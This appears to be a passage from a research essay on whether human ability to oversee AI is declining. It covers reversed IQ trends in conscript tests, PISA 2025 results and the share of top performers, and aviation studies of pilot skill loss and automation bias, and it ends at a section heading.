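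Scores have kept rising elsewhere too. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports gains in Austria between 2005 and 2018. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on most subtests among Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016. These are selected groups, but their work includes monitoring automated systems. Winter and colleagues note research suggesting that scores are rising in poorer countries while falling in richer ones, so the world's supply of able candidates for oversight work could grow even if Scandinavia's shrinks.

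*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, combines more than 3,000 score changes from 1909 to 2025. The yearly change ranges from a loss of 0.11 IQ points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. A single national IQ trend can therefore hide opposite changes in different abilities.

### Whether the test still measures the same thing

To read a falling score as falling ability, researchers need measurement invariance: people with the same underlying ability must have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whatever year they were born in. A simple model of one part of a test is:

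expected score = starting level + weight × ability

The starting level of each part of the test reflects how easy that part is for everyone, and its weight reflects how strongly scores on it depend on the underlying ability. If both stay the same from one cohort to the next, a lower average score suggests lower ability. If the words on a vocabulary test become obscure, its starting level drops and scores fall even though ability has not changed.

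In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) applied this kind of model to the Norwegian conscript test, whose three parts cover figure patterns, similar words and mathematics. The rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from figure patterns, and the later fall came from words and mathematics. Neither change reflected a change in the general ability that the three parts share. The commentator Cremieux explains in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the model fitted the data badly whenever the researchers held the starting levels equal across cohorts.

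RiotIQ, a test vendor, says in its summary of the paper that pattern scores have held steady since 1993, while mathematics scores have dropped below their 1957 level. It says Nordmo and colleagues think the test's vocabulary has become dated and Norwegian schools have shifted from hand calculation towards mathematical concepts.

Cremieux goes too far in concluding that public discussion of the Flynn effect should stop. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reviews 33 publications on conscript tests and urges caution about the trends, but points out that flaws in measurement do not rule out a real decline. A narrow loss can also matter. If young Norwegians have become worse only at arithmetic, their general ability is intact, but they may be slower to notice that a figure in an AI-written budget is ten times too large.

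Wahlkrantz and Melin also found that the Norwegian test has changed more than its reputation suggests. The army modernised the arithmetic questions in the 1960s, switched them to multiple choice in the 1990s and moved the test to computers in 2011. The switch to multiple choice is unlikely to have caused the fall, since guessing should have raised scores, but it makes comparing 1985 scores with 2005 scores less exact.

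The best evidence for a real loss of reasoning comes from Germany. Oberleiter and colleagues compared 19,474 pupils aged about 15 who took a figure-pattern test in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Scores fell by about five IQ points over the period. The test passed a strict check of invariance, so the researchers interpret the fall as a genuine change in ability.

However, nearly three quarters of that fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. An invariance check looks for questions that have become easier or harder relative to the others, so if working on a screen made all the questions harder in the same proportion, the difference would appear in the model as lower ability. Between 2018 and 2022, when both groups used computers, scores fell by only about 1.4 points, and that period included the pandemic.

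Results also conflict between countries. Scores on figure patterns held steady in Norway but fell in Germany and among the American volunteers. Word scores fell in Norway, while verbal reasoning scores barely changed in the United States. A general loss of reasoning ability across rich countries should have produced more consistent results.

### Explanations for the falls

Some direct evidence supports schooling as a cause of the decline. Teasdale and Owen found that attendance at Denmark's academic upper-secondary colleges peaked in 1998, the same year as test scores, and fell from 49.1% to 44.3% by 2000. Students at these colleges scored 12 points higher than other young men. But even if the colleges caused that whole difference, the drop in attendance would explain only about 0.6 of the 1.4 points lost by 2000. Scores had also not recovered by 2004, although attendance almost had. Teasdale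 and Owen add that weaker reasoning could instead have made academic study less attractive.

What schools teach may matter more than how long pupils stay in school. Norway's move away from hand calculation is consistent with mathematics scores falling while pattern scores held steady. Reduced memorisation is a weaker explanation for a general decline, because Teasdale and Owen list the shift from rote learning to problem-solving among the likely causes of the earlier rise in Danish scores.

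Less reading could explain the fall in Norwegian conscripts' word scores, but so could old-fashioned words in the test, and the data do not record what the men read. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether scores fell as much on words that are still common. Screens could explain the more recent falls, but not the start of the Scandinavian ones, unless "screens" includes television and the home computers of the 1990s.

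Changes in how familiar people are with tests could raise or lower scores. Figure puzzles became common in games and children's books, which may have helped raise scores, while pupils who grew up with computers may have found paper tests unfamiliar. Teasdale and Owen discussed the idea about computers in 2005 and found little hard evidence for it.

If conscripts tried less hard, scores would fall while ability stayed the same. Wahlkrantz and Melin cite a Danish study in which less motivated men generally did better on the test than more motivated ones, so low motivation does not seem to distort the results. But that study compared men with one another and did not measure whether effort had changed since the 1990s. Low effort is a more serious concern with the American scores, because the volunteers had nothing at stake.

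Specialisation is a more hopeful explanation for falling scores. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports that scores on different abilities have become less closely linked, perhaps because people now develop some abilities at the expense of others. A test that averages many abilities could then show a decline among people who are better than their parents at the work they do. This trade-off might even be an advantage for specialist auditors.

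### Horvath's testimony to the US Senate

In January 2026 the neuroscientist and educator Jared Cooney Horvath testified at *Plugged Out*, a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on technology and young people. "Our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age," Horvath said, according to Austin County News Online. FOX 13 News' *Doctors warn Senate that Gen Z cognitively underperformed previous generation* reported the claim that Gen Z, roughly those born from 1997 onwards, is the first generation to do worse than the one before. McNeill's theory of declining human judgement relies partly on such testimony.

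Horvath's *Written Testimony* presents no series of intelligence scores to support its claim that Gen Z is the first generation less capable than the one before it. It dates the decline to the mid-2000s and links it to the spread of computers in classrooms. But Norwegian scores peaked in 1993 and Danish scores in 1998, so the decline in Scandinavia began with men born in the 1970s and early 1980s. If lower scores prove that a generation is less capable, Gen Z was not the first, and classroom computers did not start the decline.

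Horvath also lists attention among the abilities that have declined, but the sources cited for this section of the testimony include a 2024 meta-analysis whose title reports "better test performance" on attention between 1990 and 2021.

Horvath gives the average effect of classroom technology on learning as −0.13 standard deviations. The published average was about +0.29, but Horvath subtracts 0.42 to represent the effect of ordinary teaching, arguing that education studies exaggerate benefits and that schools should expect more than a result above zero. Many such studies already compare pupils who use a technology with pupils who get ordinary lessons, so for those studies the adjustment subtracts the effect of ordinary teaching twice. The adjusted figures may help a school decide what to buy, but they do not show that technology made pupils less able.

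The testimony's remaining evidence on ability comes mostly from international school surveys, which measure what pupils have learned and need separate examination.

### From test scores to catching AI errors

Intelligence tests are somewhat relevant to oversight. Wahlkrantz and Melin describe them as strong predictors of performance at work and in education. A person who learns quickly and handles complexity well will probably make a better evaluator, other things being equal.

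But that research compares people who took the same test at about the same time, and a difference between generations can mean something else. A high vocabulary score may identify the young Norwegians in any one year who read widely and follow arguments well, whereas a lower average in 2008 than in 1993 may partly reflect words going out of use. The link between scores and job performance within a generation therefore does not show that a later generation with lower scores will do its jobs worse.

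Taking an intelligence test is also a different task from overseeing AI, and none of these studies asked people to find mistakes in a machine's work. The Danish conscript test allows five minutes for 24 verbal analogies, each with a correct answer that the candidate can work out from the page. An auditor has to look for a fault in a system that usually works, without knowing whether there is one. Success depends on knowledge of the field and a willingness to doubt a fluent answer, which the Danish test doesn't measure.

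Denmark's fall from its peak to 2004 was about 1.3 IQ points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A person's training and experience could easily outweigh a difference that small. Larger falls, such as the five points in Germany, would be more concerning if they continued and were not partly a result of the switch to computers.

A fall in test scores matters for auditors and other specialists only if it reaches the highest scorers. *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) found that the Norwegian test's pattern questions measure ability poorly at the upper end of the scale, so the test is particularly unsuited to showing whether a fall reaches that group.

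## Whether school and adult skills are falling, and whether the fall reaches the top

School surveys cover far more countries than conscript tests do, and they include girls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has run the largest survey, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), since 2000. PISA tests how well 15-year-olds can apply what they know in reading, mathematics and science. A fall in its scores is good evidence about what a generation can do near the end of compulsory schooling, though weak evidence about general intelligence.

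PISA's science test also resembles oversight more than a figure puzzle does. Its "top performers", the students who reach level 5 or 6 on a six-level scale, can detect flawed interpretations of data, judge whether a source is credible and explain the limits of a model.

### The PISA 2025 results

More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the latest test, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. Outside the OECD, scores fell by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics but held steady in science.

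Scores within a country typically have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the reading fall is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. On an IQ scale that would be about four points, three times the fall among Danish conscripts between 1998 and 2004. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. At that rate, the reading fall would equal nearly a year and a half of learning. This conversion is rough because the gain ranges from around 10 points in Serbia to around 25 in the United Kingdom.

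The three subjects began to fall at different times. Science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The declines in reading and science began about a decade before ChatGPT came out.

The weakest students lost the most. One in five students tested in OECD countries now falls below the basic level in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) puts the figure at 29% when it also counts 15-year-olds the test did not cover, assuming they would have scored below the basic level. Students below that level in reading struggle to understand simple texts. They will have trouble following a public argument about AI safety, so this part of the decline directly affects voters' role in oversight.

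### Less skill or less effort

PISA results do not count towards students' grades, so scores could fall because students try less hard. In most countries, students reported putting less effort into the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The reading test opens with simple statements that measure reading speed and accuracy. The share of students who rushed through these and got them wrong also rose, from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

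The OECD checked whether fatigue or disengagement had produced the decline. PISA randomly assigns students to take reading in the first or second hour, so the two groups should be equally able. If tiredness had caused the fall, scores should have fallen more among students who took reading second, but in most countries they fell more among those who took it first. The OECD also examined responses to a set of statements about school life, some of which contradict each other, such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school". A student who gives the same answer to all of them is probably not reading them. On average across 23 OECD countries, slightly fewer students did this in 2025 than in 2018.

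Two other findings make it unlikely that low effort explains the whole decline. Students take the science and reading tests in the same sitting, and science scores barely changed between 2022 and 2025 while reading fell by 14 points. A general loss of interest in the test should have lowered both. Schleicher also reports that most of the falls in reading followed earlier falls in PIRLS, a separate reading test taken at about age 10. It is more likely that many of these younger children were already reading less well than that they too had stopped trying.

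The OECD concludes that the decline is unlikely to be a measurement error and that changes in the mix of students do not explain it. But skill and effort are hard to separate in reading, because a student who can follow a long text but does not keep reading gets the same score as one who cannot follow it. Success rates fell fastest on tasks with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they fell particularly on tasks that required students to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and least on tasks that required them to find a single fact.

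Whether people are unable or unwilling to concentrate matters less for oversight than it might seem. A person reviewing a long record of an AI agent's actions has to keep reading when nothing seems wrong, and someone unwilling to do that will miss errors just as someone unable to would. But a professional has reasons to concentrate that a 15-year-old taking a test with no consequences does not.

No single cause explains the decline. School closures during the pandemic explain less than many people assume. Sweden had no closures in the peak months of 2020, yet its reading scores fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and its scores did not change significantly. The OECD also points to less reading for pleasure, more time on social media, more pupil absence and more class time lost to disruption. Reading scores tended to fall more in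 countries where fewer students called themselves curious, but this could be because weaker readers lose interest or because less interested students read less.

### AI use and science scores

By 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who used AI to summarise texts, research a topic or draft written work scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. This is a correlation, and Schleicher notes that struggling students may be more likely to use AI. In Thailand and Macao, students who used AI weekly or daily to draft written work scored more than 20 points higher than their classmates.

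Students' purpose in using AI seems to matter. Students who used a chatbot once or twice a week "to help me learn" scored about the same as students who never did, according to the OECD.

The finding closest to oversight is that, among daily AI users, students who regularly assessed AI-generated information in lessons scored 13 points higher in science, as reported in The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The lessons may not have caused the difference, because advantaged students are more likely to get them and schools that offer them may be better in other ways. Higher science scores also do not show that these students were any better at catching an AI system's mistakes. Trials that assign AI tools to students at random are better evidence of cause and effect.

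PISA's information on AI is self-reported by students, a limitation that an education professor stresses in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*. Students' answers about checking facts are also self-reported, and they don't measure how often students actually check. Across the OECD, 83% of students agree that people should check information against several reliable sources before accepting it, but only 46% both agree with this and trust scientific evidence over common sense.

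### How a falling average affects the top

Most experts come from the small group of top scorers. When the average score falls, that group can shrink a lot or not at all, depending on whose scores fall.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and that an expert needs to score at least two standard deviations above the original average. At first, 2.28% of people do. If everyone's score drops by 0.2 standard deviations, the curve keeps its shape but moves down, and the threshold is now 2.2 standard deviations above the new average. Only 1.39% of people reach it:

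(2.28 − 1.39) / 2.28 ≈ 39%

A drop equal to three IQ points has removed 39% of the potential experts. The loss is proportionally larger at higher thresholds. The share of people more than three standard deviations above the original average falls by about half, from 0.135% to 0.069%.

If only people in the lower half get worse, the average may fall just as far, but the share above the threshold stays at 2.28%. Many cases lie between these two. For example, if the average drops by 0.2 standard deviations and the spread of scores grows by 10%, the share above the threshold doesn't change, because the threshold is still 2 standard deviations above the average (2.2 / 1.1 = 2).

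PISA can show which case is closest to reality, since the OECD reports the share of top performers as well as the averages. In science, that share was the same in 2025 as in 2015, while the share of students below the basic level grew by three percentage points. In both reading and mathematics, the share of top performers fell by about two percentage points. The share below the basic level grew by 10 points in reading and about 9 in mathematics.

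The table compares the actual changes with a rough estimate of what they would have been if every student's score had fallen by the same amount. The estimate assumes that scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, and it uses a 2015 share of top performers calculated from the rounded 2025 share and the reported change.

| Subject | Change in OECD average, 2015–2025 | Share of top performers in 2025 | Expected fall in that share if all scores had dropped equally | Actual fall |
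|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | about 6% | about 3.4 percentage points | about 2 |
| Mathematics | −22 points | about 8% | about 3.3 percentage points | about 2 |
| Science | −7 points | about 7% | about 0.9 percentage points | none |

Science scores seem to have fallen only in the lower part of the distribution. The highest-scoring 10% have held steady since PISA first measured trends in science in 2006, while the lowest-scoring 10% now have their worst results on record. Reading and mathematics scores fell at both ends, but more at the bottom.

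A fall of two percentage points is large for such a small group. If the share of students who are top performers in reading fell from about 8% to about 6%, the group shrank by a quarter. In mathematics, it shrank by about a fifth. The recent decline in reading was also closer to equal across all students. Between 2022 and 2025, the average reading score fell by 14 points, and the score needed to reach the top 10% fell by 13. In mathematics, the average fell by 9 points and the top-10% threshold by only 5.

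These figures describe roughly the top 6–8% of students. Many of the people who could audit an advanced AI system probably come from a much smaller group, perhaps the top 1%, and the published averages don't show a separate trend for that group. If the decline in reading extends that far up, the share of students reaching that level could have fallen by more than a quarter.

The results at the top also differ widely between countries. In Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, science scores fell over the decade among both high and low scorers. In the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, the share of top performers in science rose. These differences matter because a few countries develop most advanced AI, and the OECD average may poorly represent the pool from which their companies and regulators hire. The US results are less certain because the country did not meet all of PISA's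 sampling standards. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) reports that the US reading average fell by 14 points after 2022, while the mathematics average did not change.

The main US school survey, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, also shows a widening gap between high and low scorers. The average mathematics score of eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, barely changed between 2022 and 2024 because high scorers improved while low scorers got worse. Among 17- and 18-year-olds, average scores in 2024 were the lowest since the current series of tests began, in 1992 for reading and 2005 for mathematics.

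### Why advantaged students fell most

One PISA result seems to contradict the stability at the top. Between 2022 and 2025, scores fell most among socially advantaged students, the quarter in each country with the highest economic, social and cultural status. Their average dropped by 20 points in reading, 14 in mathematics and 8 in science. Disadvantaged students lost only 4 points in reading and showed no significant change in mathematics or science.

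Advantaged students and top performers are different groups. Family background accounts for only about 12% of the variation in science scores within a country. About one in eight advantaged students scores below the basic level in science, and about one in eight disadvantaged students scores in the top quarter of their country. A fall in the average for advantaged students can therefore come from lower scores among the weak and middling students in that group as well as the strong ones.

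Some of the fall came from strong students. The share of advantaged students who were top performers in science fell by about two percentage points after 2022. But advantaged students make up only a quarter of all students, so this lowered the overall share of top performers by less than half a point. The measured overall share fell by 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. This comparison also covers only three years, whereas the finding that the top held steady in science covers ten.

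The share of top performers in reading fell by four percentage points among advantaged students. This lowered the overall share by about one point, which is around half of the overall fall since 2022.

These falls are a warning about the next decade because advantaged students are more likely than others to be top performers and to go on to the long training that experts need. Another round or two of similar falls would probably reduce the share of top performers in science too. But a change between two rounds could be temporary, and we cannot tell from the scores alone why these students did worse.

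### Skills after the age of fifteen

Someone who reads poorly at 15 may read well by 30. To see how much skills change between those ages, the OECD compared PISA with its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. It matched the students who took PISA in 2009 with adults born in the same years who took the survey in its first round, in 2011–12, or in 2023, when they were about 30.

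In many countries, including Germany, Japan, England and the Nordic countries, average literacy kept rising after age 15. In Estonia, the gains appeared larger among high scorers. In Hungary and South Korea, the average at 30 was about the same as at 15, because the weakest adults had fallen back while the strongest continued to score well. Lithuania and Slovakia declined more broadly, with losses reaching well above the middle of the distribution. The comparison follows generations rather than individuals and links two different tests, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that study and work can build on what people learned at school, and that strong readers usually keep their skills into their thirties.

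This generation took PISA when reading scores were near their peak. The students tested in 2025 will turn 30 in about 2040, so nobody can yet know whether they will catch up. If literacy grows after 15 because people read difficult material at university and at work, the gains could shrink once AI summarises that material for them.

The adult survey also compares people of all ages over time. In the decade between the first round and the 2023 results, average literacy rose significantly in only two countries, Finland and Denmark. Gaps between high-scoring and low-scoring adults widened in many countries, mainly because the lowest scores fell the most. Finland and Denmark have both had large falls in PISA, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting adult skills from school tests.

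### The growing supply of graduates

The number of people who reach a high standard can grow even if their share of the population falls, because more people now have the chance to develop their abilities. According to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, about 264 million students were in higher education in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2000. UNESCO also found that the world's research workforce grew by almost 14% between 2014 and 2018, about three times as fast as the population.

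On the same bell curve, if the share of people above the expert threshold falls from 2.28% to 1.39%, a field has to recruit from a population 64% larger to get as many experts as before (2.28 / 1.39 ≈ 1.64). To make up for losing a quarter of top readers, the population has to grow by a third. Higher education has grown by much more than that.

But counting graduates exaggerates the growth in potential experts. In a country that raises the share of young people going to university from 20% to 50%, most of the strongest students were already going. The additional graduates may gain a great deal from their degrees without many of them reaching the level of the top few per cent. The increase matters more for oversight in countries where very able young people previously had no access to higher education.

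PISA offers some evidence about widening access at an earlier stage. Cambodia has brought many more 15-year-olds into secondary school over the past decade, which could have lowered its average by adding weaker students. To allow for this, the OECD looked at the score that the top 25% of all 15-year-olds reach, including those not in school. In Cambodia, that score rose in all three subjects. In Paraguay, it rose in science and mathematics and held steady in reading.

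Cambodia still has almost no top performers, however, and even a student who just makes its top 10% in science scores below the OECD average. Countries like it may eventually produce many more experts, but they will not fill a shortage in the next few years. Places that already score highly can produce more experts sooner. Students in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the four Chinese jurisdictions that took part, averaged 612 points in mathematics, about one and a half standard deviations above the OECD average. But these areas are among China's richest and do not represent the whole country.

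A larger worldwide supply of educated people also helps only if they can do the work where it is needed. A hospital in Oslo cannot easily replace a Norwegian radiologist with a mathematician from Shanghai, and a government may not let a foreign national audit its military's AI systems. For specialties that recruit internationally, the growth in educated people probably outweighs the losses at the top that PISA has found so far, but it helps less in professions that depend on local language, licences or security clearance.

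## Whether pilots lose skills when aircraft fly themselves

School surveys and intelligence tests describe the people professions recruit, but capable recruits can still lose skills at work. Airline flying has one of the longest records of experts supervising a machine that does much of their job. Researchers can also test pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off, which separates lost skill from automation bias.

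### What cockpit automation does

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, distinguish two kinds of work that automation now does for airline crews. The first is hand-eye work. An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates and displays steering commands, which a pilot flying by hand can follow.

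The second kind is mental. A flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg at the right moment. An alerting system monitors the instruments, reports faults and often recommends a remedy.

The crew programs the route, checks what the computers do and takes over when they fail. For instance, when the flight management computer picks a new point to begin the descent, pilots are supposed to check it with a rough calculation of their own. Many airlines also let pilots switch the automation off now and then for practice. Airline pilots therefore have more chances to keep their skills than someone who has stopped flying, but how well they keep them depends largely on whether they use those chances.

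### Hand-flying and recent practice

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, compared 126 pilots at one European airline. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and had each made about 16 landings in the previous month. The long-haul pilots flew the larger A340 and had made two to four. In a simulator, each pilot had to fly an approach to Munich by hand, without the flight director, in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school did.

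In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had about 15,000 flying hours each, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had about 3,400. The airline picked the pilots at random because confident hand-flyers are more likely to volunteer for such a test. The captains' typical deviation from the path was more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits that pilots must meet in a licence test.

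The two groups also differed in age and aircraft. An A340 weighs over four times as much as an A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Habit may also explain part of the gap. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) found that short-haul pilots kept correcting small height errors in 78% of cases, compared with 57% for long-haul pilots, who more often let a small, steady error stand. Some long-haul pilots may have been saving effort, though the researchers had asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible.

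According to Haslbeck and colleagues, a large 2009 analysis by Matthew Ebbatson found that hand-flying in the previous few weeks mattered more to pilots' manual flying skill than their total career flying hours. For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, and they had rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified.

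Both Airbus fleets are highly automated, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of practice. Pilots who landed about 16 times a month stayed accurate even though they worked with automation every day. This supports the repair view for hand-flying, since it suggests regular practice can preserve the skill without pilots giving up the autopilot.

### Keeping track of the flight and finding faults

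Casner and colleagues tested both kinds of skill in the same people. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and varied how much automation each could use. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all switched off.

Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact. They counted an error when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots in speed or 300 feet in altitude, or far enough off course to push the deviation needle to the end of its scale. When the pilots flew an arrival without the autopilot or flight director, they went off course only once in 48 opportunities. They struggled more after abandoning a landing, a busy phase in which they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director. Casner's finding is compatible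 with the Airbus results, because the error limits were too loose to catch much of the imprecision that the Airbus studies measured.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, they had to find their way by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But they then lost track of what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

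The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five then strayed from their altitude. In the third fault, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Fifteen pilots eventually worked out the problem, but half of all the pilots had set off the warning at least four times.

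Overseeing AI mostly requires the skills that held up worse in this experiment. Someone supervising an AI agent has to follow a long series of steps, notice when one does not fit, and work out why. If those skills fade faster than manual ones, a person could still look competent at the controls after losing much of the ability to supervise.

The study does not establish that the pilots' mental skills had decayed, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. They may always have found it harder to diagnose a faulty airspeed reading than to hold a course. Pilots who practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

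A 1971 experiment gives better evidence of decay. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had significantly deteriorated. But these pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch a computer navigate on every trip.

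Pilots may keep a skill by watching the computer do the task, if they pay attention. Casner and colleagues interrupted their pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). They may have lost their skills by not following what the computer was doing, but inattentive people might navigate badly in any cockpit, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

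### Experiments on automation bias

Pilots can also miss a fault they are able to recognise. Reading an airspeed indicator is among the first things a pilot learns, but UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* describes an airliner that slowed to an unsafe speed on its approach to San Francisco and crashed because nobody in the cockpit noticed in time.

The best-known experiment on this problem put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that a real engine fire would also show on five other indicators. During one flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose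 a fire.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which pilots missed an average of about 55% of staged automation failures when no alert drew attention to them. Later writers often quote this figure as an error rate, but it is not an error rate for ordinary flying. The experiment also had no comparison group flying without automation, so it cannot show how many failures pilots would have missed anyway. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. The pilots who checked more were those who already felt accountable, and they may just have been more careful people.

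Linda Skitka, one of the researchers, then ran an experiment with a comparison group, using 80 students instead of pilots. *Automation* describes a simplified flight task in which the students tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave correct advice on 88 of 100 events, no advice on six and a false instruction on six.

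| Type of event | Average correct responses with the aid | Average correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students using an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce and followed 65% of its false instructions. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same unannounced events. All the students had the same training, so the difference is due to automation bias, not lost skill.

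The aid still reduced errors overall, because it prevented about 11 on ordinary events and caused about six when it failed. But if an error during one of the aid's failures did twice as much damage as an ordinary error, the aid would have done more harm than good. In safety-critical work, errors during failures often do more damage, because the situations where an automatic system fails can be the most dangerous ones.

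Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling people they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias in advance reduced the false instructions people followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but it did not help them notice events the aid had missed. This is discouraging for AI companies that rely on a second reviewer or a reminder to check. However, the students had less at stake than professionals, and each second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

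### Air France 447

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of inadequate hand-flying caused by too little practice and training. The official 2012 report by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, describes a more complicated set of causes.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic engine power control disconnected. The aircraft also lost its automatic protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The readings became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot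 disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The sequence began with poor hand-flying, since keeping the existing power and nose position would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the speed readings returned. But the crew had several minutes to recover and did not, because they never worked out what was happening. They did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and they did not respond effectively to a stall warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Casner's pilots had similar trouble with false airspeeds, although 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when the first stall warning went off.

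The report is weaker evidence that the pilots had lost skills they once had. The two co-pilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the emergency began, had no high-altitude training in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. This part of the failure is therefore closer to never-skilling than to skill loss. Friedrich (2021) notes an older concern that pilots who begin their training in highly automated cockpits may never develop extensive hand-flying skills.

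The displays could also have misled well-practiced pilots. The crew got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director's commands disappeared and came back several times, and some were to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. A case study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits in CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

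The BEA listed all these factors without estimating how much each contributed. More hand-flying practice might have prevented the first mistake. A clearer warning and training in the specific fault would have more directly addressed the failure to diagnose it.

### The airline safety record

Air travel has become much safer over the decades in which researchers have worried about pilots' skills. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in a 2024 study that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the risk was about 39 times lower, at one death for every 13.7 million boardings.

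Automation deserves some of the credit for safer flying. Olson writes in *Identifying and Mitigating Risks* that automation has improved safety, among other benefits, but has also created new problems, such as pilots misunderstanding which mode the system is in. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades, so we cannot tell from the safety record alone how much automation contributed.

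It does show that weaker pilots and safer flights are compatible. The risk from emergencies that need a pilot is roughly:

accidents per flight = emergencies per flight × chance that the crew fails to cope

If automation prevented nine out of ten such emergencies but made crews twice as likely to mishandle the rest, accidents would fall by 80%. An airline could reasonably accept that loss of skill, though it would do better still to keep the automation and restore the skill. The same reasoning supports Appiah's argument that the combined performance of people and machines is what counts.

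### How far the comparison with AI goes

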